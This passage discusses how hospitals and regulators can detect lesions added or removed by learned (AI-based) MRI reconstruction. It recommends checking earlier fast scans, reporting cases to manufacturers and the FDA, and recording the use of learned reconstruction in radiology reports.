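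Manufacturers in the United States must monitor and report harm from their devices, and the FDA can order further surveillance of some class II products. This system is more likely to detect lesions that reconstruction adds, such as the false cartilage damage in a 30-year-old man's hip scan, than lesions it removes.

Hospitals therefore have to look for lesions lost in reconstruction. When a conventional scan shows a lesion that an earlier fast scan did not, staff should check whether the lesion was already there, and reconstruct the old raw data without the network if they still have it. They should report the case to the manufacturer and the regulator even if the patient came to no harm. The prostate review recommends recording the use of learned reconstruction in every radiology report. Hospitals could then find the earlier scans and count all their fast scans, a total they would need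 to calculate an error rate.
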